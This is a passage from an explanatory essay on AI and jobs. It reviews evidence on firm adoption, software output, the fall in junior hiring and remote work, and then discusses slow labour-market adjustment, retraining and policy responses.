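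Some firms have adopted AI too early and had to retreat. Axios mentions Klarna, which pulled back from AI-led customer service, and Deloitte, whose AI-assisted report for a Canadian province turned out to be full of errors. Such experiences should make other firms more cautious for a while.

#### What happens to the rest of the job

When AI takes over part of a job, it can leave the person who holds it better or worse off. In *Expertise*, as Krass describes it, David Autor and Thompson argue that the outcome depends on whether the remaining tasks require more expertise than the ones removed. Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks were left mostly with solving problems and making decisions, so their wages rose and their numbers fell. Inventory clerks were left with tasks like counting and weighing stock, which almost anyone can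 learn, so their wages fell and their numbers rose.

"Exposure to AI" doesn't specify which of an analyst's tasks AI takes over, though her pay and number of colleagues depend on it. If AI reconciles the figures and she interprets them, she can expect higher pay and fewer colleagues, like the accounting clerk. If AI interprets the figures and she only corrects the formatting, she can expect lower pay and more colleagues.

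Employment also depends on demand. If cheaper reports lead clients to order many more of them, the firm may need as many analysts as before. If clients order about the same number, it will need fewer, however well the analysts work with AI. This doesn't give workers more time to adjust, but it means the number of tasks AI can do is a bad estimate of the number of jobs at risk.

### How far firms have adopted AI

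The Census Bureau regularly asks a nationally representative sample of American businesses whether they use AI. In September 2023, 3.7% did, according to Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*. By mid-2025, the share was around 9%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it at 17–20% between December 2025 and May 2026.

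At least part of this last jump comes from a change in the survey question. Until November 2025 it covered AI used in "producing goods or services", and since then it has covered AI used in any business function. A firm that used ChatGPT only for marketing could have answered no before the change and yes after it.

Estimates of AI use at work depend heavily on who is counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but that these firms had 32% of all employees, since large firms use it more. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Many of them presumably use it without their employer having decided to adopt it.

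Firms have been fairly good at predicting their own adoption. At the start of 2025 about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that the actual rate was in line with this by the end of June. A year later firms expected the rate to reach 22% within six months, which may have been slightly too optimistic, since it had not passed 20% by early May. But these predictions give only six months' notice, which is too short for someone who needs a new occupation.

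Before the survey question changed, the log-odds that a firm used AI rose by about 0.54 a year. As a rough extrapolation, if that pace continued from 18% at the end of 2025, half of all firms would use AI by late 2028 and 80% by 2031. Weighted by employees, the dates are mid-2027 and the end of 2029. Using AI somewhere in the business is a much lower bar than leaving a whole task to it, so most workers would feel the effects well after these dates. The dates suggest that adoption will trail capability by a few years, as the window argument requires. But the trend comes from a period when AI was far less capable, and firms have a stronger reason to adopt AI quickly when a model can finish a day's work without help.

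#### More code, fewer extra products

AI tools have spread furthest in software, and even there much of the gain is lost before the product is finished. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who started using AI tools with similar ones who didn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of changes developers submitted by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own.

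But according to MIT Sloan, the same developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still need people, such as deciding what to build and reviewing the result. They estimate that AI can hardly substitute for human effort in this process, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 (at zero, extra work by AI would be useless without more human work). In four app marketplaces, they also found more new apps but no increase in total use.

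This supports the argument that workers will have time to adjust, because a large jump in what AI does can leave most of the human work in place. But that may not last, because people are a bottleneck only while AI isn't trusted to review and release code. If it becomes reliable enough for that, output could rise quickly even if AI gets no better at writing code.

### What has happened to young workers

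The most cited evidence that AI is already eliminating jobs comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American firms. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month, and sorts occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up.

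There is no sign of widespread job losses in the sample. Total employment rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed of the five occupation groups, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as that of their peers (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. There is no comparable gap among older workers.

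The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations were no more likely to lose their jobs than young workers elsewhere. The fall in young people's employment is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, with no such pattern where they mostly use it to help with tasks.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause, and some of their own checks weaken the case for it. The estimated effect falls from 18 percentage points to 9 when they compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large national survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. Either ADP's clients are unusual or the effect was smaller nationally.

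#### Remote work

The main rival explanation is remote work. Junior employees are harder to train and supervise when their colleagues are at home, so firms that went remote may prefer experienced people. The two explanations are hard to separate because they apply to mostly the same jobs. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) finds a rank correlation of 0.77 between how exposed an occupation is to AI and how well it suits remote work.

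One study analyzes 243 million hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Exposure to either remote work or AI, taken alone, predicts a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When both go into the same regression, the effect of remote work remains and the effect of AI shrinks sharply, often becoming indistinguishable from zero. The study estimates that, compared with construction carpenters, about one in 20 hires of financial analysts has switched from junior to senior.

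The timing of the fall in junior hiring also fits remote work better than AI. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026) quotes the Harvard economist David Deming, who says the fall began about six months before ChatGPT existed. Allwork.Space's *Remote Work May Be To Blame For Gen Z's Entry-Level Hiring Crisis* (2026) reports that the New York Fed links jobs that people can do remotely to as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) describes a study in which the economist Joshua Mask finds that new workers in such jobs earn less than others, but finds no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

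Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that accounting for remote work reduces their result only from 18 points to 15. They also find the gap in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they repeat Lambert and Schindler's analysis on payroll data as closely as they can, AI is still associated with a decline in junior hiring. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler use online résumés and job postings.

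Remote work and other effects of the pandemic probably explain much of the decline up to 2024. They explain the widening since then less well, because the shift to remote work was largely over while AI was improving quickly. The pandemic's effects and AI could also have combined. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a post in Deming's newsletter Forked Lightning, suggests that remote work broke junior jobs into separate, documented tasks that are easier to automate.

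#### What this means for the window

If AI did cause much of the decline, employers acted before models were reliable. GPT-4, the best model of early 2023, had a 50% horizon of only three and a half minutes. Firms may have hired fewer juniors because a senior employee with an AI assistant could do some of their work, or because they expected better models soon. In that case, the assumption that employers act long after AI becomes capable would be wrong for people who haven't been hired yet.

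Job losses would have to accelerate sharply for Amodei's forecast to come true. The number of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, which is only a rough proxy for entry-level office jobs, has fallen by about 3% a year since late 2022. It would have to fall by about 14% a year from now on to reach half its 2022 level by May 2030, the end of his original range. AI capability is improving fast enough that such an acceleration isn't absurd, but it hasn't appeared in the payroll data yet.

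### How long people take to adjust

The best-studied recent case of large, lasting job losses in the United States followed the surge in imports from China after 2000. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that the surge leveled off around 2010, but that the areas most exposed to it still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019.

In later work with colleagues, they followed individual workers and found that the number of jobs in these places did recover. Most of the recovery came from people who had been too young to work when the factories closed, and many of the new jobs were in low-paid services. Employment recovered as one generation of workers replaced another, which takes far longer than any estimate of the adjustment window.

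New jobs may also arrive later than job losses. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) uses Census records on American firms since 1978 to explain why losses show up first. Existing employers can cut jobs right away, whereas much of the growth builds up gradually through successive groups of new firms. Each group keeps about 80% of the employment it starts with, so most of that growth lasts.

Office workers may do better than factory workers did, because they usually have more education and savings and tend to live in cities with many kinds of employers. But factory workers could, at least in principle, move into service jobs that imports didn't affect. If AI improves at nearly all text-based work at once, office workers would have to leave that kind of work altogether to make a similar move.

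#### Retraining

Retraining has a mixed record. A large randomized trial of the main US job-training programs of the 2010s found that giving people access to funded training, on top of help with their job search, didn't raise their earnings over the next two and a half years. Programs that select applicants carefully and train them for specific jobs in growing industries have raised earnings by more than 10% in several trials. But these programs are small, and it's unclear how well they would work for millions of people. Reviews of many training studies also find that the benefits typically take two or three years after the course to appear.

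Someone who starts a one-year course at the beginning of 2027 might therefore see most of the benefit around 2030. On the MIT curve, that is soon enough for the analyst, because models don't reach 95% on her report until early 2031. At the pace OpenAI measured on its own research tasks, models would reach 95% on day-long tasks in mid-2028, a few months after she finished the course. If she had retrained for another text-based occupation, AI would catch up there too, within a few years at most.

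The claim that people can adjust within several years is the weakest part of the argument. That is enough time for a motivated person to change jobs and for a firm to reorganize a department but, judging by what happened after 2000, not for a region or an occupation to recover from large losses.

### Which policies fit

Mertens and colleagues want governments to design policies for broad AI improvement across occupations rather than for automation in a few narrow areas. This makes sense if progress follows the MIT curve, because moving people from one exposed office job to another would be expensive and gain them only two or three years. Longer unemployment benefits or *wage insurance*, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paid job, are safer because they don't depend on guessing the right occupation. If AI shifts a large share of income from workers to the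 owners of companies, taxes will matter more than training.

Targeted help is more useful if job losses come suddenly and in particular occupations, as they might on METR's curves or in a recession. Longer notice before mass layoffs would give people time to look for work while they still have a salary. Retraining is also more likely to help in this case, since AI would still be unable to do some harder tasks for several years.

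Neither set of policies does much for young people who don't get hired. They usually can't claim unemployment benefits, don't get notice of a layoff and don't appear in layoff statistics. Subsidies for apprenticeships or first jobs would reach them, but they might pay firms for hires they would have made anyway. If remote work is the main reason they aren't getting hired, employers could redesign hybrid work around training and mentoring, as the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* suggests. This would be cheaper than subsidies and need no new law.

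Recent proposals in the United States have been modest compared with the warnings. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would require large companies to tell the Department of Labor how many people they laid off, hired or retrained, and how many positions they chose not to fill, because of AI. This would improve the data and could show some of the missing jobs for graduates, but companies would still have to judge for themselves which changes were due to AI. Amodei goes further in his January 2026 essay. He calls for better data on which jobs AI is changing, asks companies to reassign staff where they can instead of laying them off, and expects governments will eventually need more progressive taxes.

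It is uncertain whether governments will use the time to help workers adjust. The United States had a program of retraining and income support for workers who lost their jobs to imports, but it stopped accepting newly displaced workers in July 2022 because Congress didn't renew it.
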